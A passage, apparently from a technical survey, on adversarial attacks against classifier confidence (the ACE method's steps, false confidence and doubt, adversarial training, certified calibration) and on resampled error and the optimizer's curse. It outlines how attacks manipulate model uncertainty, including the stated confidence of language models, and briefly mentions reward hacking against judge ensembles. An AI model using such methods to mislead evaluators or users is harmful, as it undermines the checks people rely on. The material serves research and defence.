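The classifier now abstains on the cat and answers on the dog. Adversarial error at this limit is 50%, the same as the ordinary error rate, because no change this small can alter the cat's label and the dog's label was already wrong. The version of adversarial error that counts only confident errors rises from 0 to 50%, but it doesn't count the loss of the correct answer that the classifier now withholds.

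### The ACE attack

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) presented a general attack of this kind, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It moves correct predictions towards the decision boundary, where the classifier would switch to another label, and wrong predictions away from it. For each image, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels.
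2. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right, or raises it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the label changes, return to the original image and try again with half the $\epsilon$.
4. After 15 failed attempts, leave the image as it was.

In the white-box version, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and computes the gradient directly. In the black-box version, the attacker can only query the classifier for labels, and takes the gradient from an ensemble of substitute networks.

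Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), multiplied by 1,000, for the EfficientNetB0 network. Its accuracy was 77.67% in every row.

| Largest change per pixel | AURC, black-box | AURC, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.0005 | 78.8 | 291.5 |
| 0.005 | 185.1 | 553.3 |
| 0.05 | 300.9 | – |

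Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. Abstaining at random would give an AURC of about 223. The worst possible order puts every wrong answer above every right one. The selective risk is then 1 until coverage reaches the error rate $e$, and $e/\phi$ at any higher coverage $\phi$, which gives

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\max} = e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{\phi}\,d\phi = e(1-\ln e) \approx 0.558$$

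for $e = 0.2233$, or 558 on the table's scale. At 0.005, the black-box attack left the confidences only slightly better than a random order, and the white-box attack came close to the worst order possible. Almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were then wrong.

The black-box attack works better when the substitutes resemble the target. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten ResNet50 networks as substitutes, and a change of 0.005 raised the AURC of another ResNet50 from 69.9 to 436.9, a much larger increase than for EfficientNetB0. The results for the smallest changes are less realistic, because a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale and would be lost if the attacker had to save the image in an ordinary 8-bit file.

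Ensembles resisted small changes better than single networks. With changes of 0.0005 in the white-box setting, the AURC was 269.0 for a single ResNet50, 154.8 for an ensemble of five and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, most of this advantage disappeared. The AURC of the five-network ensemble rose about eightfold, from 63.8 to 523.3, compared with 555.4 for the single network.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked a network, MobileNetV2, using the variance between ten runs with dropout as its uncertainty. The attack raised the AURC from 120.4 to 624.3, even though it was computed with dropout switched off. Another target was SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. For one version of SelectiveNet, the error rate among its answers on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

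### Attacks without the true labels

ACE requires the attacker to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to guess which ones are. They add that some attackers would not care whether the predictions are right, such as someone who wants a lender to be very confident about every approval.

An attacker who doesn't know the correct labels can also use the classifier's own confidence as a guide, lowering high confidences and raising low ones. If a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one 80% of the time, reversing the order of the confidences reduces this to 20%.

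In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on four models that give text answers to questions about images. They limited pixel changes to 8/255, saved each altered image in 8-bit form, and required the model to generate exactly the same answer as before. They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probabilities of the words in the answer and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

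Before the attack, the median chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one in confidence was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations. When the attacker didn't know this, it fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two confidence measures that allowed a fair test.

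Abstention can then do more harm than good. On one test set, half of the answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have given 50% accuracy. Accepting only confident answers gave 74.4% accuracy before the attack and 18.2% under it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried checking the answers with a separate model. This worked when the attacker had no access to that model, but an attacker with full access could mislead it just as badly.

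Researchers have also extended these attacks beyond images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks on graph neural networks, which make predictions from the links between items. The attacker alters the graph to change the confidence but not the label.

### False confidence and false doubt

ACE raises some confidences and lowers others, but an attacker may want only one of these effects. False confidence makes a system accept answers that it should have passed to a person. It harms whoever relies on the answers, such as a lender that grants loans to people who will default.

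False doubt makes a system abstain when its answer was right. This harms people waiting for a decision and the reviewers who must handle the extra cases. If a post office machine sorts 90% of the letters and clerks sort the rest, false doubt about one in nine of the machine's letters doubles the clerks' work. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is uncertain. An attacker could overload the hospital by raising the model's uncertainty for every patient, without knowing the right diagnoses.

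The owner of the model can also be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how an institution could train a model to be unsure about selected groups and then use that uncertainty as a reason to refuse them service. This need not reduce the model's accuracy on other inputs. A calibration test can expose the manipulation, because the model will be right about those groups more often than its confidence implies.

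False confidence is especially dangerous for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, because any label it gives them is wrong. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers. The classifiers abstained when their confidence was below 90%. The attack raised confidence in whichever label the classifier already favoured, changing each pixel by at most 0.016, or about 4/255.

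| Method | Abstained before attack | Abstained under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | 43% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% |

DUQ uses radial basis functions, which keep confidence low far from the training data, while DUE and SNGP use Gaussian processes. DUQ abstained on every unaltered house number, but on only 4% of house numbers when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.063.

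The two ensembles may be weaker than they look, because Zeng and colleagues attacked them with a single step and the other methods with ten. The ordinary ensemble abstained more often with larger changes, on 76% of the images at 0.063. An attacker allowed a larger change could still have used the smaller one, so the single step was probably too long.

It may be easier to make a classifier falsely doubtful than falsely confident. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a small Bayesian network and found that lowering its uncertainty on unfamiliar images was harder than raising it on familiar ones.

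### Does adversarial training protect the confidence?

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training also protects a network's uncertainty. One reason is that it makes networks less confident to begin with. Suppose there are two labels, and the first has a true probability of $z$ for some input. Ordinary training pushes the network's probability $\alpha$ towards $z$. If an attacker can always shift $\alpha$ by $\beta$ in the harmful direction, adversarial training instead minimises

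$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best probability to report is 74%, not 90%. If a network starts out underconfident, its confidence must rise more before it becomes overconfident.

Resistance to label changes also limits false doubt, because with two labels, confidence can't fall below 50% unless the label changes. But this limit is weak. In the opening example, the attack could not change the cat's label but still lowered the classifier's confidence to 53%.

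Ledda and colleagues tested the argument on 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, using projected gradient descent to push their confidence as high and as low as possible. On ordinary images, 21 of the networks were underconfident on average. After the attack that raised confidence, only nine were overconfident.

Ledda and colleagues ranked the networks by the average difference between the highest and lowest entropy the attack could produce. A small difference is not always a good sign, because a classifier that reports the same probabilities for every input has a difference of zero. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was about 39 percentage points too low on ordinary images. Ledda and colleagues consider the first-ranked network's result unreliable, because the network's design interferes with attacks that use gradients.

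All 23 networks had adversarial training, so these results don't show how much it helped. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried four variants of ACE on networks with and without adversarial training. They measured calibration error in bins holding equal numbers of predictions, and limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

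| Dataset and training | Calibration error, no attack | Calibration error, worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training prevented most of the damage from these attacks on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated under no attack than the ordinary network was under the worst attack. Temperature scaling could correct the adversarially trained network's underconfidence by enlarging its scores, but this would also enlarge the attacker's changes to them.

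Calibration error doesn't show whether right answers still rank above wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training:

| | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.67% | 76.56% |
| AURC, no attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| AURC, black-box, 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| AURC, black-box, 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| AURC, white-box, 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
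| AURC, white-box, 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

The AdvProp network did slightly worse on ordinary images and much better under weak attacks, but it had no advantage under the strongest ones. This doesn't refute Ledda and colleagues, because AdvProp is mainly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the RobustBench networks were trained to withstand much larger changes. Those networks' confidence is probably harder to change, but neither Ledda and colleagues nor Emde and colleagues measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones after an attack like ACE.

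### Certified calibration

A certificate for the label does not limit how far an attack can move the confidence, but some methods can prove such limits too. Gaussian smoothing, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs. This average changes only slowly as the image changes, so one can calculate a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ on the confidence for any image within a given distance of the original.

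Emde and colleagues use these bounds to find the worst Brier score an attacker could cause. If certificates also guarantee that no label changes, the worst case has every right prediction at its lower bound and every wrong one at its upper bound:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{right}}(1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}u_i^2\right]$$

Three correct predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.60 together have a Brier score of 0.106. If an attack can move each confidence by at most 0.10, the score can't exceed 0.166.

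The worst calibration error is harder to find because predictions can move between bins. Suppose ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.80 and eight are right, so the calibration error is zero. The attacker can move each confidence by 0.05. If all ten predictions stay in one bin, the error can rise only to 0.05. But if two bins meet at 0.80, the attacker can lower the right predictions to 0.75 and raise the wrong ones to 0.85. The error is then

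$$0.8 \times |1-0.75| + 0.2 \times |0-0.85| = 0.37$$

Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. Because the search may miss it, their result is an approximate certificate, not a proof. For smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the worst calibration error they found was 10.9% at a Euclidean distance of 0.05 and 56.4% at a distance of 1. Further training on attacks aimed at calibration reduced the error at a distance of 1 to 47.1%. On ImageNet, such training changed the error by only one or two percentage points.

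Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, developed a simpler method for medical images that works on existing networks without smoothing or retraining. It covers only predictions far enough from the edges of their bin that the attack shouldn't move them out of it. If no confidence in a bin can change by more than some amount, neither can their average. The bound for bin $k$ within a distance $R$ is

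$$\underbrace{|\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k|}_{\text{error on clean data}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m_k}}}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{L_k R}_{\text{effect of the attack}}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of predictions and $L_k$ is the steepest rate at which any of their confidences changes with the input. With an error of 0.04 on clean data, 100 predictions, $L_k = 1.5$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound is $0.04 + 0.136 + 0.15 = 0.326$. Nearly half of it comes from the small number of predictions.

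They tested the method on 11 collections of small medical images, with $R = 0.1$ and several attacks. On the eight collections where the test images resembled those used to compute the bound, the bound held in about 90% to 99% of the bins, but it was loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 above or below the actual calibration error. On the other three collections, which had shifted data, the bound failed much more often. For one network, it held in only 23% of bins under projected gradient descent.

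Fillioux and colleagues' method is better understood as an estimate than as a guarantee. They approximate $L_k$ by the gradient at the original image, but confidence can be nearly flat there and fall steeply a short distance away. The sampling term also doesn't account for attacks that change the label and so lower the accuracy. Emde and colleagues avoid the second problem by also requiring a certificate for the label.

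### Confidence stated in words

A language model can state its confidence when it answers, for example "B, 80%". Users and attackers can get this figure even when the company does not reveal the model's internal probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, on medical and general questions.

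These attacks lowered the stated confidence, creating false doubt. Some replaced words in the question with synonyms or introduced typing errors, and kept the changes that reduced the confidence most. Another added a string of words to the model's general instructions, where one successful string could affect every later question. An automated search built this string by starting from words related to uncertainty and recombining promising strings.

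The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, though many had much smaller effects. Synonym replacement lowered confidence on 29% of the questions, by an average of 18.5 percentage points where it succeeded. Common defences mostly failed, and some made matters worse.

The attack's effect depended heavily on how the model was asked for its confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a percentage on one set of questions, synonym replacement lowered its average confidence only from 94.7% to 94.4%. When it had to rate each step of its reasoning, the average fell from 69.5% to 62.4%. The first method is not necessarily better, since a figure that is always close to 95% is little help in telling which answers are right.

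Unlike ACE, these attacks often changed the answer too. Synonym replacement changed 22% of the originally correct answers and 35% of the originally incorrect ones. Some other attacks deleted words, which can make a question harder to understand and so justify lower confidence.

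## Resampled error

An attack on one ensemble can exploit chance features that a second ensemble, produced in the same way, would not share. Resampled error measures how often the failures carry over to the second ensemble. To compute it, an evaluator

1. draws an ensemble $S$,
2. searches the allowed set of each test input for a version that $S$ gets wrong,
3. draws a second ensemble $S'$ by the same method, independently of $S$ and of the search, and
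4. runs $S'$ on the inputs from step 2 and compares its answers with the true labels.

If $\hat x_i(S)$ is the input that the search returns for test input $i$, then

$$E_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f_{S'}(\hat x_i(S)) \neq y_i\bigr]$$

This version counts every test input, including those where the attack failed, so it is directly comparable to adversarial error. The alternative counts only the inputs that fooled $S$. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 photographs, and $S'$ is wrong on 40 of those 80 and on 3 of the other 20. Resampled error is then 43% over all photographs and 50% over the successful attacks.

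Step 4 uses the true labels because comparing the ensembles' outputs can miss a failure they share. If $S$ calls a cat a dog and $S'$ calls it a fox, they disagree, but the failure has persisted. If both call it a dog, nothing in their outputs shows that they are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general form of the second case for panels of AI judges that score answers. When every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges rating a better answer, so only outside information can expose the error.

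Resampled error also differs from the ordinary test error of a retrained model. Suppose a network errs on 500 of 10,000 held-out photographs, and a retrained copy also errs on 500. Both have an ordinary error rate of 5%, whether or not they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 25, and the copy's error rate on the first network's mistakes would be 5%. If they shared 300, that rate would be 60%.

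Researchers usually study this as transferability, where inputs made to fool one model also fool another. That term also covers attacks on models with a different design or purpose, whereas resampled error requires $S$ and $S'$ to come from the same recipe.

### How much to redraw

The result depends on which parts of the recipe the evaluator runs again.

| Redrawn | Unchanged |
|---|---|
| Dropout masks, or random noise added to the weights | The trained weights and everything that produced them |
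| Draws from the posterior | Training data, prior, architecture and usually the approximation to the posterior |
| Random seed for training | Training data, architecture, training procedure and any pretrained weights |
| Training data | Source of the data, labelling rules, architecture and any pretrained weights |
| Pretraining | Architecture, the body of text or images used for pretraining, and the data for later training |

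Pretraining is the initial training on a large general dataset, before fine-tuning on a smaller dataset for the task. A failure that persists with new dropout masks may still disappear after retraining. If it persists after retraining too, the cause may be the data, the architecture or anything else in the right-hand column.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared two of these levels using reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

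Next, one reward model selected its top-scoring answer from as many as 64, and the other models scored that answer too. The selecting model gave it the highest score, models from the same pretraining gave it a lower score, and models from a different pretraining gave it a much lower one. The gap between the last two groups remained at the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters. An evaluator who varied only the fine-tuning seed would have overestimated the quality of the selected answers.

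New data does not solve this problem if the pretraining stays the same. An earlier test trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, then used one to train a language model and the other to check the result. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this test may have understated the errors because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. Evaluators also rarely vary the architecture. *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, a survey of ensembles and related methods, notes that architecture strongly affects how networks behave away from their training data, and recommends including different architectures in an ensemble.

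In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) compared the effects of changing the seed and adding noise to the weights. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks from different starting weights, attacked one of them and tested several classifiers on the altered images. The table gives accuracy for three limits on the change per pixel.

| Classifier tested | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
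|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 74.5% | 43.5% | 15.8% |
| The attacked network with noise added to its weights | 77.7% | 77.5% | 58.6% |
| A network picked at random from the ten | 82.5% | 71.7% | 58.1% |
| Majority vote of all ten | 87.6% | 84.8% | 66.5% |

The third row understates the effect of a new seed, because the randomly picked network can be the attacked network itself. If this happened in a tenth of the trials at the largest limit, the other nine networks had an average accuracy of $(58.1 - 0.1 \times 15.8)/0.9 \approx 62.8\%$, and the resampled error was about 37%. Zhou and colleagues report that the attacked network was often picked in a similar test on handwritten digits.

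The last row compares a single network with an ensemble, so it isn't a resampled error. Part of the improvement comes from voting, which also makes an ensemble more accurate on unaltered images. The attack was also weak: it took only ten steps and left the attacked network with 15.8% accuracy, at a limit where a thorough search would be expected to reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

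### Attacks that barely succeed

Resampled error also depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes an input. Zhou and colleagues tried an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to produce a chosen wrong label. Adding noise to the weights raised accuracy against this attack on CIFAR-10 by up to 69.7 percentage points. The noise no longer helped when they required the attack to succeed by a wider margin.

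The three-pixel classifier from the section on adversarial error shows why. It calculates a score of $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose a second draw of the weights gives $4.2x_1 - 2.9x_2 + 2.1x_3 - 1$.

| Largest change per pixel | Altered pixels | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.35 | −0.15 ("dog") | 0.03 ("cat") |
| 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.20 | −1.50 ("dog") | −1.35 ("dog") |

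The two classifiers are almost the same, and the same attack defeats both if it uses a slightly larger change. An evaluator who stopped searching at the first success would report a resampled error of zero. To test whether a weakness persists, the evaluator should continue the search to the edge of the allowed set.

### An inequality

Let $L(S,x)$ be the loss of ensemble $S$ on input $x$, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let $x^*(S)$ be the input in the allowed set that maximises it. If $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the same recipe, then

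$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_x L(S,x)\bigr]}_{\text{adversarial loss}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\max_x \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(S,x)\bigr]}_{\text{worst fixed input}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(S',x^*(S))\bigr]}_{\text{resampled loss}}$$

Adversarial error is the loss an attacker can cause by choosing an input after seeing the ensemble. Resampled error is an intermediate measure, the loss an attacker can cause when they know exactly how the ensemble is generated but must choose one input before it is drawn.

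The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as any single value. For any fixed input $x$, this means $\max_{x'} L(S,x') \ge L(S,x)$ for every $S$. Averaging over $S$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_{x'} L(S,x')] \ge \mathbb{E}[L(S,x)]$. This is true for every $x$, including the one with the highest average loss.

For the second step, let $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(S',x)]$. Because $S'$ is independent of $S$, its expected loss at the chosen input is $g(x^*(S))$, which can't exceed $\max_x g(x)$. Averaging over $S$ preserves this inequality. Both ensembles come from the same recipe, so $\max_x g(x)$ is the quantity in the middle.

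The first step requires an exact maximiser. Projected gradient descent can stop too early, and the measured adversarial loss may then be lower than the loss on the worst fixed input, or even lower than the resampled loss. If resampled error repeatedly exceeds adversarial error, the search on $S$ was probably poor. The second step holds for any attack that sees only $S$, even a weak one, because the proof uses only the attack's independence from $S'$. It would also hold for an attacker who had studied many other ensembles.

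Both steps concern averages over draws. A single $S'$ can be worse than $S$ by chance, so evaluators should repeat the test with several pairs.

Resampled loss can be lower than the average loss on the allowed set, even though an attacker chose the inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs, and the loss is the probability that the ensemble gives to the wrong label. On five of the inputs, every ensemble gives the wrong label 0.4. On the other five, each ensemble gives it 0.9 on one input, picked at random, and 0 on the other four.

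| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | | 0.90 |
| Worst fixed input | | 0.40 |
| Average over the ten inputs | $(5 \times 0.4 + 0.9)/10$ | 0.29 |
| Resampled loss | $0.9/5$ | 0.18 |

The attacker always picks the input with 0.9, which is usually harmless to the next ensemble, $S'$. Picking one of the other inputs would have done less damage to $S$ but more than twice as much damage to $S'$ as the chosen input does.

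The loss on the worst fixed input can be bounded for some randomised classifiers. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) considers classifiers whose distribution of answers changes only slightly within the allowed set. Suppose such a classifier mislabels a photograph in 2% of draws, and no allowed change can raise this probability by more than 5 percentage points. The worst fixed input then causes an error in at most 7% of draws, so by the inequality resampled error is also at most 7%. Adversarial error could still be 100% if the attacker sees the draw before choosing the input.

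### The optimizer's curse

Statisticians and economists know the first part of the inequality from a different problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. The option they choose tends to be one whose value they have overestimated.

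The effect is strongest when the options are equally good. Take three options and give each estimate a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* (2007), which replaced miscalculated figures in the original paper, gives the expected disappointment as the true values move apart:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
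|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For an attacker, the options are the inputs, the estimates are the losses of $S$, and the true values are the average losses over all draws. The disappointment is the adversarial loss minus the resampled loss. It is large when no input is much worse than the others on average, and small when the recipe has a real weakness that the attacker finds. In the two-spheres experiment, it was large for the MCMC ensemble and almost zero for the bootstrap ensemble.

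Searching through more answers makes the overestimate of the top answer worse, but only slowly. Afrin and Shihab bound how much an ensemble of judges overestimates the highest-scoring of $K$ answers. If the error of the average score has variance $v$ and no heavy tails, the expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, not counting any offset shared by all the answers. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 doubles $\ln K$, which raises the bound by 41%.

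Overfitting is a closely related problem. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision that minimises the loss on a sample will, on average, look better on that sample than it really is. Engineers test models on held-out data for this reason, and redrawing the ensemble applies the same precaution to an attack.

A double estimator avoids this optimism by selecting an option with one sample and evaluating it with another, just as resampled error selects inputs with $S$ and evaluates them with $S'$. Van Hasselt introduced it in 2010 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and has to estimate how good its best action is. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) contrasts the double estimator's downward bias with the upward bias of a single estimator.

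*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is on average at least as high as the highest true mean, and that the double estimate is on average at most as high. The double estimate is too low on average whenever an option that isn't the best might be selected. If all options are equally good, it has no bias, because every choice is then a best choice.

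Van Hasselt also showed that the double estimate can be further from the truth than the single one. Suppose every ensemble gives the wrong label 0.90 on one particular input. Each ensemble also gives it 0.95 on one of 100 other inputs, picked at random, and 0 on the rest. The attacker chooses the input where $S$ gives 0.95 over the one where every ensemble gives 0.90. The adversarial loss is then 0.95, close to the 0.90 of the worst fixed input, but the resampled loss is only $0.95/100 \approx 0.01$. A low resampled error therefore doesn't rule out a weakness that every ensemble shares.

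No estimator is unbiased in general, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of experiments that compare several treatments, distinguishes three quantities that correspond to the gaps in the inequality. In the ten-input example they are:

- the global winner's curse, $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$, which is how far the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value
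- the selected winner's curse, $0.90 - 0.18 = 0.72$, which is how far it exceeds the true value of the option selected
- regret, $0.40 - 0.18 = 0.22$, which is how much worse the selected option is than the best one

Resampled error measures how well a particular set of attacks still works after retraining. It gives only a lower bound on the error for the worst fixed input, which is the value needed to assess the best attack on the training recipe.

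An evaluator with two ensembles can attack each one, test the results on the other, and average the two estimates. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes this averaging for double estimators. Averaging reduces the random variation but not the downward bias.

### Ten thousand inputs

Suppose an allowed set contains 10,000 inputs, and each ensemble has an independent 1% chance of being confidently wrong on each one. In a second case, every ensemble is confidently wrong on the same five inputs. An evaluator needs a way to tell these cases apart.

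Adversarial error can't distinguish the two cases. Even without the five shared failures, the chance that an ensemble gets all the inputs right is $0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}$, so a thorough attacker always succeeds and adversarial error is 100% in both cases. The ordinary error rate barely helps. The shared failures raise it from 1.00% to 1.05%, or from about 100 failures to about 105, but the number of failures already varies by about 10 between ensembles by chance.

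Now let the attacker pick one of the failures of $S$ at random. Without the shared failures, $S'$ fails on it with a probability of 1%. With them, five of about 105 failures are certain to recur and each of the other 100 has a 1% chance, so resampled error is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.01}{105} \approx 5.7\%$$

This looks reassuring, although there are five inputs that always work. A more careful attacker would draw several ensembles and keep only the inputs that defeat them all. Each additional ensemble removes about 99% of the chance failures and none of the shared ones. Calculated from the expected numbers, the results are:

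| Ensembles defeated | Chance failures left | Shared failures left | Resampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 83.5% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 99.8% |

If the ensembles share no failures, an attacker who requires an input to defeat three of them has only a 1% chance of finding one. Any input the attacker finds still has only a 1% chance of defeating the next ensemble.

The evaluator can also learn more from a single pair of ensembles by testing $S'$ on every failure of $S$ instead of just one. Without shared failures, $S'$ makes about one error on the 100 inputs and has about a 0.4% chance of making five or more, whereas with shared failures it always makes at least five. The number and identity of the recurring failures are therefore more informative than the 5.7%.

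In practice, allowed sets are too large to check every input, so attackers look for shared failures by following the gradient of the prediction averaged over many draws.

### The angle between two gradients

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) considers classifiers that average their predictions over random draws, such as dropout and Bayesian neural networks, and works out when an attack on one set of draws succeeds on another. The attacker calculates a change $\delta$ to the input using an attack set $A$ of draws. The classifier then labels the altered input using a separate inference set $I$.

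Suppose both sets label the original input correctly and every score is a linear function of the input. For a wrong label $c$, let $m_c$ be its margin, meaning the true label's score minus the score of $c$, as calculated with $I$. Let $g_c$ be the vector that points in the direction in which this margin falls fastest and whose length is the rate of the fall. If $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $g_c$ and $\delta$, the margin after the attack is

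$$m_c - \|g_c\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha_c$$

The attack fails if and only if this is positive for every wrong label. For each $c$, that means either $\cos\alpha_c \le 0$ or

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m_c}{\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c}$$

The right-hand side is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the attack. With a margin of 1.2 and a gradient of length 4, the boundary is 0.3 away if the attacker moves straight towards it. At 60° to that direction the distance doubles to 0.6, and at 90° or more the attacker never reaches the boundary.

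Deep networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer proved a second theorem, which assumes that the gradient of the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Replacing $\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c$ with $\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|$ then gives a condition that guarantees the right label. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an attack can pass through the region of a wrong label and come out on the other side. In a test on 100 pictures of clothing, the guarantee covered almost none of them once the attacks were large. The linear condition doesn't guarantee the right label for deep networks, but it predicted their accuracy well for small attacks.

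The angle depends on how many draws each side uses. Let $\mu$ be the average of $g_c$ over all draws, and let $r$ be the total variance of a single draw's gradient divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. In the simple case of many dimensions, equal noise in every direction and an attack that takes one step along its own gradient, with $n_A$ draws for the attack and $n_I$ for the prediction,

$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/n_A)(1+r/n_I)}}, \qquad \|g\| \approx \|\mu\|\sqrt{1+r/n_I}$$

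The product of the two determines how much margin the attack removes per unit of distance. For $r = 10$, with lengths in units of $\|\mu\|$:

| Draws for the attack | Draws for the prediction | Angle | Gradient length | Margin removed per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73° | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 48° | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 25° | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 48° | 1.41 | 0.95 |
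| 100 | 1 | 73° | 3.32 | 0.95 |

Däubener and Fischer reached four conclusions, and the table illustrates the first three:

- More draws make an attack stronger, because they reduce the noise in its direction.
- No number of draws makes the attack match the best direction against $I$, because $I$ is still random.
- The number of draws used for the prediction does not affect robustness. Using fewer widens the angle but lengthens the gradient, and the two effects cancel.
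- Classifiers are more robust if their gradients vary more between draws or have a shorter average.

With unlimited draws, the attack removes 1.00 units of margin on average, exactly as much as it would from a classifier that used the exact average prediction, so the second conclusion doesn't imply a lasting advantage for the defender. But the attacker can't exploit the particular draws in $I$. With one draw for the prediction, an attacker who had seen it could remove 3.32 units. The same difference appears in the inequality, where more draws bring the attacker closer to the worst fixed input but not to the adversarial loss.

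Däubener and Fischer tested their conclusions on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with a single gradient step based on 100 draws and measured its accuracy with fresh draws. Subtracting those accuracies from 100% gives the resampled error at the level of new masks or new weight draws:

| Network | Ordinary error, 100 draws | Resampled error, 1 draw | Resampled error, 100 draws |
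|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Bayesian network | 14.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
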